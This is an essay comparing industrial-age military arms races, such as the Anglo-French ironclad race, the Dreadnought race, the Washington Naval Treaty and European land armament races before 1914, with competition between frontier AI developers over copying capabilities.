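# Matching a Rival's Innovation: Industrial-Age Arms Races and the Competition Between AI Developers

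## What matching a rival means and why it can seem safe

Between the 1850s and 1918, the armies and navies of the industrial powers usually copied or countered a rival's new weapon within months or years, so answering an innovation looked safe. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now copy one another's advances too. Does the military history mean that an AI developer should copy each advance its rivals make?

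Matching means acquiring a capability that a rival has introduced. In 1904 only France had field guns that absorbed most of their own recoil and so could fire rapidly. By 1908 Britain, Germany and Austria-Hungary had them too, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Countering means reducing the effect of a rival's capability in another way. A gas mask, for example, protects a soldier against gas whether or not his own side has any.

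A lead is how far one side is ahead of the next, in time or in capability. The French gun outranged its German equivalent by 1,000 meters. Replication lag is the time between the first appearance of a capability and a rival's working equivalent. For the atomic bomb it was about four years, from the American use of the weapon in August 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, by Downs, Moran and colleagues, recounts that the Soviet test came far earlier than the Americans expected, partly because Stalin had informants inside the American program. A lead can continue after a rival has replicated the capability. In the autumn of 1949 the Soviet Union had a tested device, while the United States had a large and growing stockpile.

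An arms race is a competition in which rivals increase or improve their weapons in response to one another. The United States and the Soviet Union were in one from 1949 at the latest. (Writers disagree about whether the phrase suits competition between AI companies.)

Rivals can also agree on limits so that neither has to keep matching the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union pledged to freeze their numbers of ballistic missile launchers and tightly restrict missile defenses. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, another encyclopedia entry, each government wanted both to slow the race and to restrain the other as much as possible.

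### The case for matching

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, gave the best-known general argument for why states match their rivals in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them to protect them, so those that fall behind in military power suffer for it. They therefore tend to imitate the most successful military power, and their forces grow alike over time. The German army's adoption of the machine gun fits this argument fairly well. Erich Ludendorff, then on the General Staff, prided himself on telling useful weapons from "humbug". The Germans at first resisted the gun, but later adopted it so that nobody would outgun them.

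Rivals imitate each other because they fear being left without an answer. American officials expressed this fear in November 1949, when they were debating whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the American armed services, told the Secretary of Defense that Soviet possession of such a weapon without American possession "would be intolerable". The Chiefs wanted to match a weapon that no one had yet built and that the Soviet Union might not have been working on.

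The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the bomb program, split three to two against building the Super at that time. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, who was in the majority, sent both sides' views to President Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). Gordon Dean, in the minority, thought that renouncing the weapon would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe, with no good effect on Moscow. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about international controls, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Lilienthal argued that the stockpile already deterred an attack, and that the extra damage a Super could do to Russia was not significant. Two of the commission's scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, thought the United States should hold back on condition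 that the Soviet Union pledged to do the same.

The document is useful because the five commissioners agreed on so much yet gave opposite advice. They all accepted that the Soviets could probably build the bomb in about the time the Americans would need, that two such programs would intensify the arms race, and that the weapon might leave the United States more exposed than Russia, since an enemy could deliver it by ship.

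Truman sided with those who wanted to build, because he could not be sure that Stalin would match any American restraint. The first successful Soviet test came soon after the first American one. Supporters of matching can fairly take this as vindication, since the United States might well have come second if it had waited. But the United States never offered a mutual ban, so we do not know how Stalin would have responded to one.

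A subtler argument for matching is that it can end a race. Downs reports that some game theorists advise a state to show that it will build only enough to cancel any advantage its opponent could gain. An opponent who sees that extra weapons will bring no advantage has less reason to pay for them.

### The security dilemma

That advice assumes that the opponent can tell a cancelling move from a threatening one, which it often cannot. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the term security dilemma for situations in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that big could also raid another country's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended.

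The table shows how two sides can end up armed even though both would prefer otherwise. Each side chooses to hold back or arm, and the numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| A arms | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A does better by arming whether B holds back (1 instead of 2) or arms (3 instead of 4). B reasons the same way, so both arm and end up in the bottom right corner, where each gets its third choice. If both had held back, each would have gotten its second choice. Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma.

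Jervis found a historical example that nearly matches this table. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, compared the possible outcomes of building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson did not mention the outcome in the top left corner of the table, where neither side builds.

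Not every rivalry has these payoffs. In what Jervis calls the Stag Hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best and arming alone second. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Here a side arms only because it doubts the other, so good enough reassurance would solve the problem. In a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance is useless because each side would exploit a rival it trusted. If the two expect to meet again indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible there too, because each would give up the option of arming if the other were bound to do the same. Downs cautions that historical arms races have followed different patterns of incentives and that no single strategy works against all of them.

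Of everything in the table, Jervis cares most about how badly a side suffers if it holds back while the other arms (the 4). A state that can survive being second can wait to see what its rival does before choosing. Jervis writes that such states "need not match" the arms of others in peacetime. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions, but Austria had strong neighbors on every side and could not. In 1949, part of the quarrel over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb was about how long the United States could safely be behind. Opponents of the program thought the country had enough margin to wait, and advocates thought it did not.

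The table also treats arming as a single choice, when in practice each move provokes the next. Lewis Fry Richardson, whose mathematical model of arms races appeared in 1960, made each side's increase depend on its rival's previous increase. In the simplest version, each side answers with an increase *k* times as large. Suppose one side adds 100 guns. If *k* is 0.8, the next increases are 80 and 64, and the race slows to a stop. If *k* is 1.2, they are 120 and 144, and the race accelerates until the two sides can no longer sustain it, at which point Richardson expected war. If *k* is 1, each side matches the other exactly and the race continues at a steady pace. Downs objects that the model's states react like automatons, and real governments do have more foresight. Still, the model shows why doing slightly more than a rival, just to be safe, can have very different results from doing the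 same.

### Why imitation is not automatic

The argument so far has assumed that a side that wants to match its rival can do so, but some can't. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. Under this adoption-capacity theory, as he calls it, the more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the fewer states adopt it and the longer the first adopter keeps its advantage.

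The history of the aircraft carrier casts doubt on both. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, describes how the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 and then used it mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships. The Royal Navy was best at fighting with battleships, and its admirals had built their careers on them. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship. They saw that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield with striking power of its own, and they overtook the Royal Navy. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries have never tried to match the carrier and have instead countered it with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of Horowitz's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

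An innovation's financial and organizational demands can also differ. Nuclear weapons cost an enormous amount but require rather little reorganization. The obstacle to adopting suicide bombing was organizational. Al-Qaeda took it up, but the older Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had established methods that had worked for them, did not.

This seriously weakens the simple version of Waltz's claim, and Horowitz concludes that imitation is far more complicated than Waltz first suggested. But the theory also identifies conditions under which copying should be quick. Technology with commercial uses generally spreads faster than purely military technology, because firms everywhere have their own reasons to acquire it. Railways spread across Europe to carry goods, which made it hard for any army to keep an advantage in rail transport for long. Prussia was the first to combine railways,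 rifles and the telegraph, although its neighbors had all three, and others then reorganized to follow. Software also tends to spread faster than hardware.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue instead that weapons have become harder to imitate over time. Imperial Germany managed to build a battleship comparable to HMS Dreadnought, the British ship of 1906, but when they were writing, China was struggling to produce fighters to rival the American ones. They attribute the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of military technology, which has outweighed the help that imitators get from globalization and spying. If they are right, the lags before 1918 were short partly because the machines were simpler, so we can't assume similar lags for a modern technology.

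### What AI developers copy

AI has features of both pictures. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models are programs that have learned from vast amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training one takes a lot of expensive computing hardware, which keeps most would-be imitators out.

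Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Someone who obtains a copy therefore spends very little compared with the developer that trained the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The replication lag is practically zero for the people who download it, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

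A rival can also learn from a model whose weights are kept secret. In a process called distillation, the rival puts a large number of questions to the stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so that its model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities. The older weapons had no close equivalent, since no army built a better field gun just by watching where the enemy's shells fell.

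### Four questions for every case

Some organizations can copy some technologies quickly, but speed alone does not make copying safe. Whether it was safe in a particular case depends on four further questions.

The longer a state takes to match a rival's innovation, the longer it is exposed. A delay that only inconveniences one state can be fatal to another, as Jervis's comparison of Britain with Austria illustrates.

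Matching a rival's weapon does not necessarily cancel the harm it can do. A gas mask directly protects its wearer, whereas a second hydrogen bomb cannot stop the first once it has been launched and protects its owner only by making the other side afraid to launch. Sometimes matching replaces one harm with another. Horowitz notes that machine guns helped a side attack when it alone had them, but helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War when both sides had them, along with barbed wire.

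The payoff table includes only the two rivals, but the harm could have spread beyond them. The American commissioners warned Truman that the radioactivity from perhaps ten Supers might pollute the earth's atmosphere to a dangerous extent. People in countries outside the race would have breathed the same air, and an American bomb to match the Soviet one would not have protected them.

A state that matches a rival's weapon can create new dangers, because it gives the rival a reason to move on to the next weapon and adds a second stockpile that someone can misuse or set off by accident.

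## Battleships: Britain and its rivals from 1858 to 1922

For much of the nineteenth century the Royal Navy was content to let other countries invent new warships. It had the biggest fleet in the world, so it had the most to lose from an invention that made existing ships obsolete. If a rival built something new, Britain copied it and then built more of it. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) quotes the rule as "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate". For example, the French navy equipped its fleet with guns that fired explosive shells in 1837, and Britain adopted them two years later.

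### Gloire and Warrior

In March 1858 France began building Gloire at Toulon. Navies already had steam engines, iron plating and shell-firing guns, but nobody had put all three into one large seagoing warship. A British officer, Colonel Claremont, visited the yard and also watched the French fire at iron plates from 20 metres. Hollow shot turned to dust, while cast-steel shot split the plates but did not get through. The French were so sure of the result that they planned no more wooden battleships, which they expected to be obsolete in ten years.

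Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the design of British warships, at first played down the French ship. Then, in a memorandum of 1858, he set out British policy. Because Britain had so large a navy, it was not in its interest to adopt a change that would force it to build a new class of costly ships. Once a foreign power had built such ships, however, matching them became a matter "not only of expediency, but of absolute necessity". Walker wrote that France had now started building them, so Britain had to do the same at once.

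The Admiralty ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859, and the ship entered service in August 1861, a year after France completed Gloire, so the replication lag was one year. Warrior improved considerably on Gloire. It displaced about 9,000 tons to Gloire's 5,600, was a knot faster, and had an all-iron hull, while Gloire's was wood under iron plates. It cost £377,000, almost twice as much as a wooden battleship.

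Andrew Lambert argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Britain deliberately let France build ironclads first, and that it was safe to wait. British designers had drawn up their own ironclad by March 1858, but the government saw no reason to start a race. Britain had far more shipbuilding capacity than France and could expect to overtake it whenever necessary.

The French also made no attempt to hide their new ships, because Napoleon III wanted the fleet to frighten Britain into supporting his plans for Europe. The British government had detailed drawings of them. The ships took years to build. France ordered ten more ironclads in 1860 and completed them only between 1865 and 1867. Britain responded by covering some half-built wooden battleships with iron. The first, Royal Oak, was ready in 1863, two years before any of the ten French ships. According to Lambert,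 British superiority was beyond dispute by 1864.

Waiting also let Britain find out what worked. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, put off ordering more iron ships until he had seen Warrior at sea, and meanwhile continued trials of guns and armour. By the end of 1863 it was clear that French guns could do little against armour, while a new British gun could pierce any armour the French had.

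Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, is much less impressed. Warrior's armour left the bow, stern and steering gear exposed. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". Achilles, an improved version with armour along the whole waterline, took so long to build that its armour was no longer the best when it entered service. In early 1861 the admirals on the Admiralty's board warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862.

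Lambert thinks that Palmerston exploited such alarms to get money for forts around the naval dockyards, which would counter the French ships without copying them. Fuller denies that the alarm was a political calculation. Both could be right, since a prime minister can exploit a fear that his admirals sincerely hold. The fear turned out to be excessive because the French ships ran years late, but the admirals could not have known that. The forts were mostly unfinished when Palmerston died in 1865, so they protected no one during the race and were useful mainly for showing Napoleon III that Britain would pay for its defence.

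A few politicians wanted to stop the arms race. Hansard records William Lindsay, a shipowner and Member of Parliament, complaining in the Commons that each navy was growing because the other was. An 1861 proposal would have limited both fleets by treaty and allowed Britain twice as many ironclads as France. Palmerston expected Napoleon III to laugh at it and reply that Britain was welcome to 40 or 48 ships if it could find the money, but that France would not stand idle.

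France eventually gave up, and Breemer concludes that the balance at sea ended up worse for France than it had been before Gloire. After that, Britain could safely lag for much longer. In 1865, after accidents with breech-loading guns, the Royal Navy went back to muzzle-loaders and kept them for about 15 years, although by the mid-1870s French and German breech-loaders had more range and penetrating power. The delay did no obvious harm, because Prussia had defeated France in 1870 and the French had cut their naval budget by a quarter to put the army first. How long Britain could safely stay behind depended on whether any rival was able to take advantage.

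### Why Britain went first in 1906

In 1889 Britain formally committed itself to a navy as strong as the next two combined. It meant to discourage competitors, but France and Russia responded by spending more, according to *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015). Germany then joined the race when Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of its naval office, got laws through parliament in 1898 and 1900 that provided for 38 battleships. His "risk theory" was that a fleet two-thirds the size of the Royal Navy would endanger British interests enough to make Britain share power with Germany.

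By 1904 Britain had 39 modern battleships completed or under construction and Germany had 24. The newest French, Russian and German battleships were very similar. They displaced about 12,000 tons, reached 18 knots, and typically carried four 12-inch guns and many smaller ones.

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906 and commissioned it that December. The ship displaced nearly 18,000 tons and carried ten 12-inch guns. Navies expected to fight at longer ranges, where small guns were of little use and their splashes made it harder to see where the big shells were landing. Steam turbines replaced the old piston engines and drove the ship at 21 knots. All existing battleships became known as "pre-dreadnoughts", and according to Echevarria, the new ship made about 50 large British warships obsolete.

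Walker had advised against exactly this. The American historian James Phinney Baxter, whom Breemer quotes, wrote that a leading navy risks turning its own fleet "into junk" and giving its rivals a fresh start when it introduces something radically new. Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained at the time that Britain had in effect scrapped its fleet at the height of its power.

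Arthur Marder's *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961) makes the usual defence of building Dreadnought, which is that the old fleet was about to become obsolete anyway. In 1903 an Italian designer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had published the idea of a ship with only big guns. The US Congress authorised two such ships in March 1905, seven months before work on Dreadnought began, and Japan was planning one as well. On this view, if someone was going to build such a ship, it was better for Britain to do it first.

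That is a good argument about where naval design was going, but it does not fully explain why Britain hurried. The American ships did not enter service until 1910. Under Walker's rule, Britain would have watched their construction and then outbuilt them, as it had with Gloire. It still had the shipyards to do so.

Historians also disagree about what Sir John Fisher, the admiral behind the ship, was trying to do. Marder thought he was preparing for Germany. Jon Sumida's *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989) argues that Fisher's main concern was money, since he had to cut a naval budget that Britain could no longer afford. In Sumida's account, Fisher really wanted the battle cruiser, which had a battleship's guns but gave up armour for speed and could do the work of both a battleship and a cruiser, and he had France and Russia in mind at least as much as Germany. Nicholas Lambert's *Sir John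 Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999) goes further, arguing that Fisher meant to guard home waters with torpedo craft and submarines and defend the empire with battle cruisers, which would have left little role for the battleship.

Matthew Seligmann's *The Royal Navy and the German Threat* (2012) put Germany back at the centre of the explanation for British battle cruisers. It argues that the Admiralty feared Germany would arm its fast ocean liners and send them after British merchant ships, and wanted battle cruisers to catch them. The speeds given in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online are consistent with this. British naval intelligence warned in 1902 about liners that could do 23 knots, and the battle cruisers could do more than 25. But the encyclopedia also describes Fisher's designs of 1904 as a way to stay flexible against every possible enemy, so Germany was probably not the Admiralty's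 only concern.

The charge that Fisher threw away Britain's lead has to be judged differently depending on which historians are right. If Sumida or Nicholas Lambert is right, Fisher did not much care about a lead in battleships. If Marder or Seligmann is right, he made Britain start the battleship race again against Germany, the rival he feared, and was betting that British shipyards would regain the lead.

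Britain's bet preserved most of its numerical lead over Germany, but Britain had to pay for a new fleet to keep it. Britain built Dreadnought in 14 months, and by the time Germany commissioned an equivalent, Britain had four dreadnoughts (as all such battleships came to be called) and three battle cruisers. By the encyclopedia's count, Britain had 34 ships of the two types in 1914 and Germany had 22, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with about 1.6 for battleships in 1904.

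### Germany's answer

Germany could not respond at once. Its yards began no new battleship between August 1905 and June 1907, while Tirpitz's staff settled on a design. A naval law of 1906 provided money for bigger ships and added to the fleet six large cruisers, which became battle cruisers. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, its shortcut between the Baltic and the North Sea, because the new ships would not fit through the locks. That work took until June 1914. Nassau, the first German dreadnought, cost about 37 million marks, compared with about 24 million for an earlier German battleship.

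| | Construction began | Launched | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloire (France) | March 1858 | November 1859 | August 1860 |
| Warrior (Britain) | mid-1859 | December 1860 | August 1861 |
| Dreadnought (Britain) | October 1905 | February 1906 | December 1906 |
| Nassau (Germany) | July 1907 | March 1908 | October 1909 |

The replication lag between Britain's Dreadnought and Germany's Nassau was 34 months from entry into service to entry into service, or 25 months from launch to launch. Nassau was only a partial match. It had twelve 11-inch guns and thicker armour than Dreadnought, but it still had piston engines and was a knot or two slower. Germany did not have a battleship with turbines until 1912.

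Germany's naval law of 1908 alarmed the British most. It cut the official life of a German battleship from 25 years to 20, so replacements fell due sooner. Germany would now start four dreadnoughts or battle cruisers a year until 1911, while Britain's programme for 1908 had only two.

Reports then arrived that Germany was secretly building even faster. Tirpitz had promised contracts to shipyards before parliament voted the money. Anyone could count the hulls in a shipyard, as Claremont had done in 1858, but the Krupp works could make guns and their heavy mountings, which also took a long time to produce, in advance and out of sight. In early 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers, and possibly 21, by the spring of 1912.

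The navy asked for six new ships. Ministers who wanted to save money, including David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, offered four. The public and the opposition press took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". The government compromised by agreeing to four at once and four more if needed, and it ordered all eight within the year.

In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts, and Britain had prepared for almost twice as many. The ships Britain ordered in a panic were still useful in 1914, when its margin would have been eight instead of twelve without the last four. But the episode shows that waiting had become harder since Walker's day. Although Britain could still outbuild anyone, it no longer felt sure how much warning it would get.

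### How the race ran down

Germany had much less money to spend on ships than Britain. Britain could tax incomes and wealth nationally, while the German government had to rely on consumption taxes until 1913. It borrowed the funds for half of its dreadnoughts. Germany also had a large army to pay for. In 1913 it spent £78.3 million on the army and £23.8 million on the navy, while Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy. British yards had spare capacity and were also building dreadnoughts for foreign customers.

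The effort also strained Germany more than Britain. Between 1902-04 and 1911-13, Germany's shipbuilding budget rose by 131 percent and Britain's by 38 percent, yet at the end of that period Britain was still spending one and a half times as much as Germany on ships.

Several attempts to negotiate failed. In 1909 Germany offered to slow its shipbuilding if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any war on the continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first and refused to promise neutrality, since that would have allowed Germany to defeat France and Russia and left Britain facing a much stronger Germany. When Lord Haldane, the war minister, went to Berlin in 1912, Germany still wanted a similar political promise in exchange for limiting its shipbuilding.

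In March 1912 Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, made a simpler proposal. Germany planned to start three big ships in 1913 and Britain would start five in reply, so he suggested that both countries start none that year. Neither would need to trust the other for long, because a new hull would soon expose any cheating. The Kaiser answered that such arrangements were possible only between allies. In October 1913 Churchill repeated the offer of a "naval holiday", under which Britain would delay four ships for a year and Germany would delay two. Germany again declined.

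The German objections to a holiday in shipbuilding had some merit, though the British thought them unreasonable. A holiday would have frozen Britain's lead and left German shipyards without work. It would also have meant abandoning the fixed building schedule that Tirpitz had spent years getting into law. If the holiday broke down, Britain had more yards with which to resume building.

The race slowed without an agreement. After Germany backed down in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, its leaders put new money into the army, whose expansion in 1912 and 1913 took priority over ships. Germany's shipbuilding budget fell by 15 percent after 1911. Churchill had announced that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead in dreadnoughts, and in early 1913 Tirpitz said publicly that he could accept such a ratio. Echevarria considers the race over by mid-1913.

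Germany's 22 ships in 1914 were 65 percent of Britain's 34, close to the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted. (Counts vary with what one includes; Echevarria gives 17 German dreadnoughts and 29 British, or 59 percent.) According to the encyclopedia, the Germans also had better gunnery, thanks to superior range finders and training. None of this produced the political result Tirpitz wanted. Britain had allied itself with Japan in 1902 and settled its quarrels with France and Russia, so it could bring its fleet home and concentrate on Germany.

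Winning the race did not make Britain entirely safe. By October 1913 Tirpitz feared that the fleet policy had been in vain, and his biographer Patrick Kelly describes him concluding fatalistically that Germany might have to gamble on war. Tirpitz's chief aide wrote in May 1914 that British superiority forced Germany onto the offensive. Echevarria treats the arms race mainly as a result of the great powers' attempts to intimidate one another, and historians no longer think it explains the war by itself. According to the encyclopedia, however, the naval rivalry helped bring Britain into the war. A side that is falling behind has a reason to fight early, and the simple rule of outbuilding everyone does not address that danger.

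During the First World War, the big British and German warships mostly faced each other across the North Sea without fighting. The combatants lost 34 battleships and battle cruisers, and Breemer finds that the guns of similar ships sank only four of them. Mines and torpedoes sank most of the others.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Germany's fleet was gone by 1919, but the United States, Britain and Japan had begun or planned huge new ones. Britain now had a rival it could not outbuild, and large war debts besides. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 battleships and battle cruisers, including many still under construction. The five leading naval powers signed a treaty in February 1922. These were its limits for the two types together:

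| | Ratio | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, so another leap like Dreadnought's would have broken it. With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed to start no new battleships for ten years, the kind of pause Churchill had earlier failed to get.

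Unlike Germany, which had refused to freeze its own position, Japan accepted three-fifths, for two reasons. First, its delegates asked for 70 percent, but American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60. Second, the United States and Britain agreed in return not to build up their fortifications across much of the western Pacific, and without strong bases there a larger fleet would find it hard to attack Japan. Jervis's point about how badly a side suffers when it is behind applies here, because Japan could be behind and still feel reasonably safe at home.

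The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each country had to tell the others when it laid down and completed a new battleship, and give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. The others could check most of this themselves, because a battleship took years to build, only a few yards were big enough, and naval attachés and newspapers followed the work. The treaty also required owners to make surplus ships unfit for combat within six months and to finish scrapping them within 18, long before anyone could build a secret replacement.

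Counting ships was easier than checking their tonnage. No signatory of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 secretly built an extra battleship while it was in force, but Italy built several cruisers that were well over the limit of 10,000 tons each. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers instead of battleships.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building Yamato, the largest battleship in history, behind screens of rope matting. American intelligence knew that Japan was building battleships again but badly underestimated Yamato's size.

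## Land armies: the European arms races of 1887-93 and 1910-14

In the winter of 1911-12, the German government moved money from battleships to the army, which slowed the naval arms race and sped up the one on land. The historian David Stevenson (2016) argues in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that the land race had more to do with the outbreak and timing of the First World War than the naval race did. He compares the land race of 1910-14 with two earlier ones. France and Prussia armed against each other from 1866 and went to war in 1870. The continental powers had a similar race between 1887 and 1893, with new weapons, war scares and successive army laws, but it ended in peace, with larger armies on all sides.

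Continental armies conscripted some of the men who reached military age each year, trained them for a few years and released them into the reserve. If war came, they recalled the reservists (mobilization) and sent everyone to the frontier by train. A government could strengthen its army by taking more men each year, keeping them longer or getting them to the frontier faster. None of this required an invention, and any great power could do it if its parliament agreed to pay.

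### The magazine rifle and the race of 1887-93

In 1886 the French army introduced the Lebel, a rifle with a magazine that let a soldier fire several shots before reloading. Its smokeless powder increased its range and eliminated the cloud of smoke that had revealed a soldier's position. Rifles of this kind could fire 20 to 30 bullets a minute.

Germany and Austria-Hungary adopted their own magazine rifles in 1888, and Russia followed in 1891. Britain's Lee-Enfield dates from 1895. A British memorandum of September 1887 recorded German fears that France was regaining the advantage. But Germany had an equivalent two years after the Lebel appeared, and France did not attack in the meantime. Copying the rifle restored the balance between the armies but did not protect their soldiers, who now all faced magazine rifles.

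The race was mainly about trained men, and the rifle was only part of it. Germany passed army laws in 1887, 1888, 1890 and 1893, and France and Austria-Hungary did so in 1889. Parliaments disliked conscription, so governments shortened the term of service but allowed fewer exemptions, which made the reserve grow faster. In France, half of each year's conscripts had served a full five years, while under the 1889 law 70 percent served three. The German army grew from 427,000 men in the mid-1880s to 557,000 after 1893, and its budget doubled in seven years. Russia lacked money for weapons and railways, so it instead increased its garrison in Poland from 227,000 to 610,000 between 1883 and 1893.

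There were good reasons to expect a war. The French war minister, General Boulanger, made speeches hinting at revenge for the defeat of 1870. Germany arrested a French frontier official and then released him. Russia and Austria-Hungary were quarrelling over Bulgaria. In 1887 the elder Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, recommended attacking Russia before it grew stronger. He had recommended a similar preventive war against France in 1875. Bismarck, the chancellor, overruled him both times with the emperor's support, and argued that rearmament could keep the peace.

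Bismarck could keep refusing more easily because the generals had no convincing plan for a quick victory. New French fortresses blocked the route Germany had taken in 1870, and the General Staff increasingly doubted that it could beat Russia quickly either. By 1890 Moltke was saying in public that short wars between great powers might no longer be possible.

Germany's rivals were also fairly easy to deter. Boulanger's movement collapsed in 1889, and France had expanded its army as far as its politics and low birth rate would allow. Russia kept spending more, but much of the increase went to Asia, and in 1897 it agreed with Austria-Hungary to leave the Balkans alone. Stevenson describes the outcome as relative stability at a higher level of armaments. By 1897-98 Germany felt safe enough on land to almost stop expanding its army and start building a fleet against Britain.

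The German War Ministry had wanted the law of 1893 to be so large that France could not keep up. The law gave Germany more soldiers, but it also led France and Russia to strengthen their alliance. Their general staffs thought the law made Germany better able to attack, and Russia therefore agreed to a military convention with France.

### How the race of 1910-14 built up

Between 1908 and 1913 the military spending of the six European great powers rose by about 50 percent. Armies accounted for most of the increase, since the naval race between Britain and Germany was slowing.

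Stevenson dates the start of the second race to 1910, when Russia reorganized its army. After Japan defeated Russia in 1904-05, Germany and Austria-Hungary had little to fear from Russia for some years. Then good harvests filled the Russian treasury, and the reorganization let army units fill their ranks with reservists faster. Russia also withdrew some troops from the western tip of Poland, and its war plan was still cautious. The reformers wanted an army that could fight in any direction, but German and Austro-Hungarian generals paid attention mostly to the faster mobilization, as one would expect from the security dilemma.

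The German fears had more substance from 1912, when Russia adopted a plan to invade Germany and Austria-Hungary at once.

Each new army law followed a diplomatic crisis or a rival's law. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco to pressure France and was disappointed with the result. Some Germans concluded that the navy was little use for such purposes and that a stronger army might do better, which helped produce the army law of 1912. That autumn Serbia and its allies attacked the Ottoman Empire in the Balkans. Serbia, which Russia supported, gained territory and became a greater threat to Austria-Hungary, and Germany passed a second, larger army law in 1913.

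France replied within the year by restoring three-year military service, which it had cut to two years in 1905. This was the obvious way for a country with fewer young men to match Germany. Keeping each group for an extra year would in theory increase the number of conscripts under arms by half, though in practice the army grew by less. Russia then prepared what it called the Great Programme, a four-year expansion that its legislature finally approved on 7 July 1914.

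The figures below come from the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Troop numbers are for peacetime, rounded to the nearest thousand, and spending is in millions of pounds.

| | Troops, 1911 | Troops, 1914 | Army spending, 1911 | Army spending, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 613,000 | 811,000 | 46.9 | 78.3 |
| Austria-Hungary | 353,000 | 494,000 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
| France | 594,000 | 850,000 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
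| Russia | 1,345,000 | 1,300,000 (1913) | 58.1 | 75.8 |

Russia's peacetime army did not grow between 1911 and 1913. The Great Programme was to bring it to 1,885,000 men by 1917, with 8,358 quick-firing field guns, compared with the 6,004 Germany had in 1914. The German generals were alarmed mostly by this planned expansion.

### Why speed mattered more than new weapons

All the great powers had magazine rifles well before 1910, and most had modern field guns. Armies were buying only small numbers of machine guns. Airships and aeroplanes attracted much attention but cost little by comparison. Quick-firing heavy artillery was more expensive, and Germany had few rivals in it. Stevenson estimates that equipment took up less than a quarter of continental army budgets.

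1914-1918-online gives technology a much bigger part, calling it the engine of the whole competition. It describes a "quiet" race in new weapons, out of public view, as spending grew faster than troop numbers. Armies did adopt a remarkable number of devices in that decade. But the argument relies on figures for total army spending, which include pay, food and barracks, so they cannot show that weapons drove the increase. Stevenson's account fits the laws better, since those were mainly about manpower.

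Speed mattered so much because of Germany's war plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and intended to send most of its army west through Belgium, defeat France, and then move troops east to face the Russians. This could work only if Russia's army was slow to arrive. In December 1913 France and Russia agreed on new railways that would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917-18. Belgium was strengthening the garrisons of Liège and Namur, two fortresses that the Germans had to take quickly.

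Even if Germany added as many men as France did, Russia's railways could still take away the time the German war plan depended on. Germany had ways to counter the railways without copying them. In 1912 it decided to modernize its fortresses on the Russian border, and it also considered building more railways of its own, but war began before it had done much of either.

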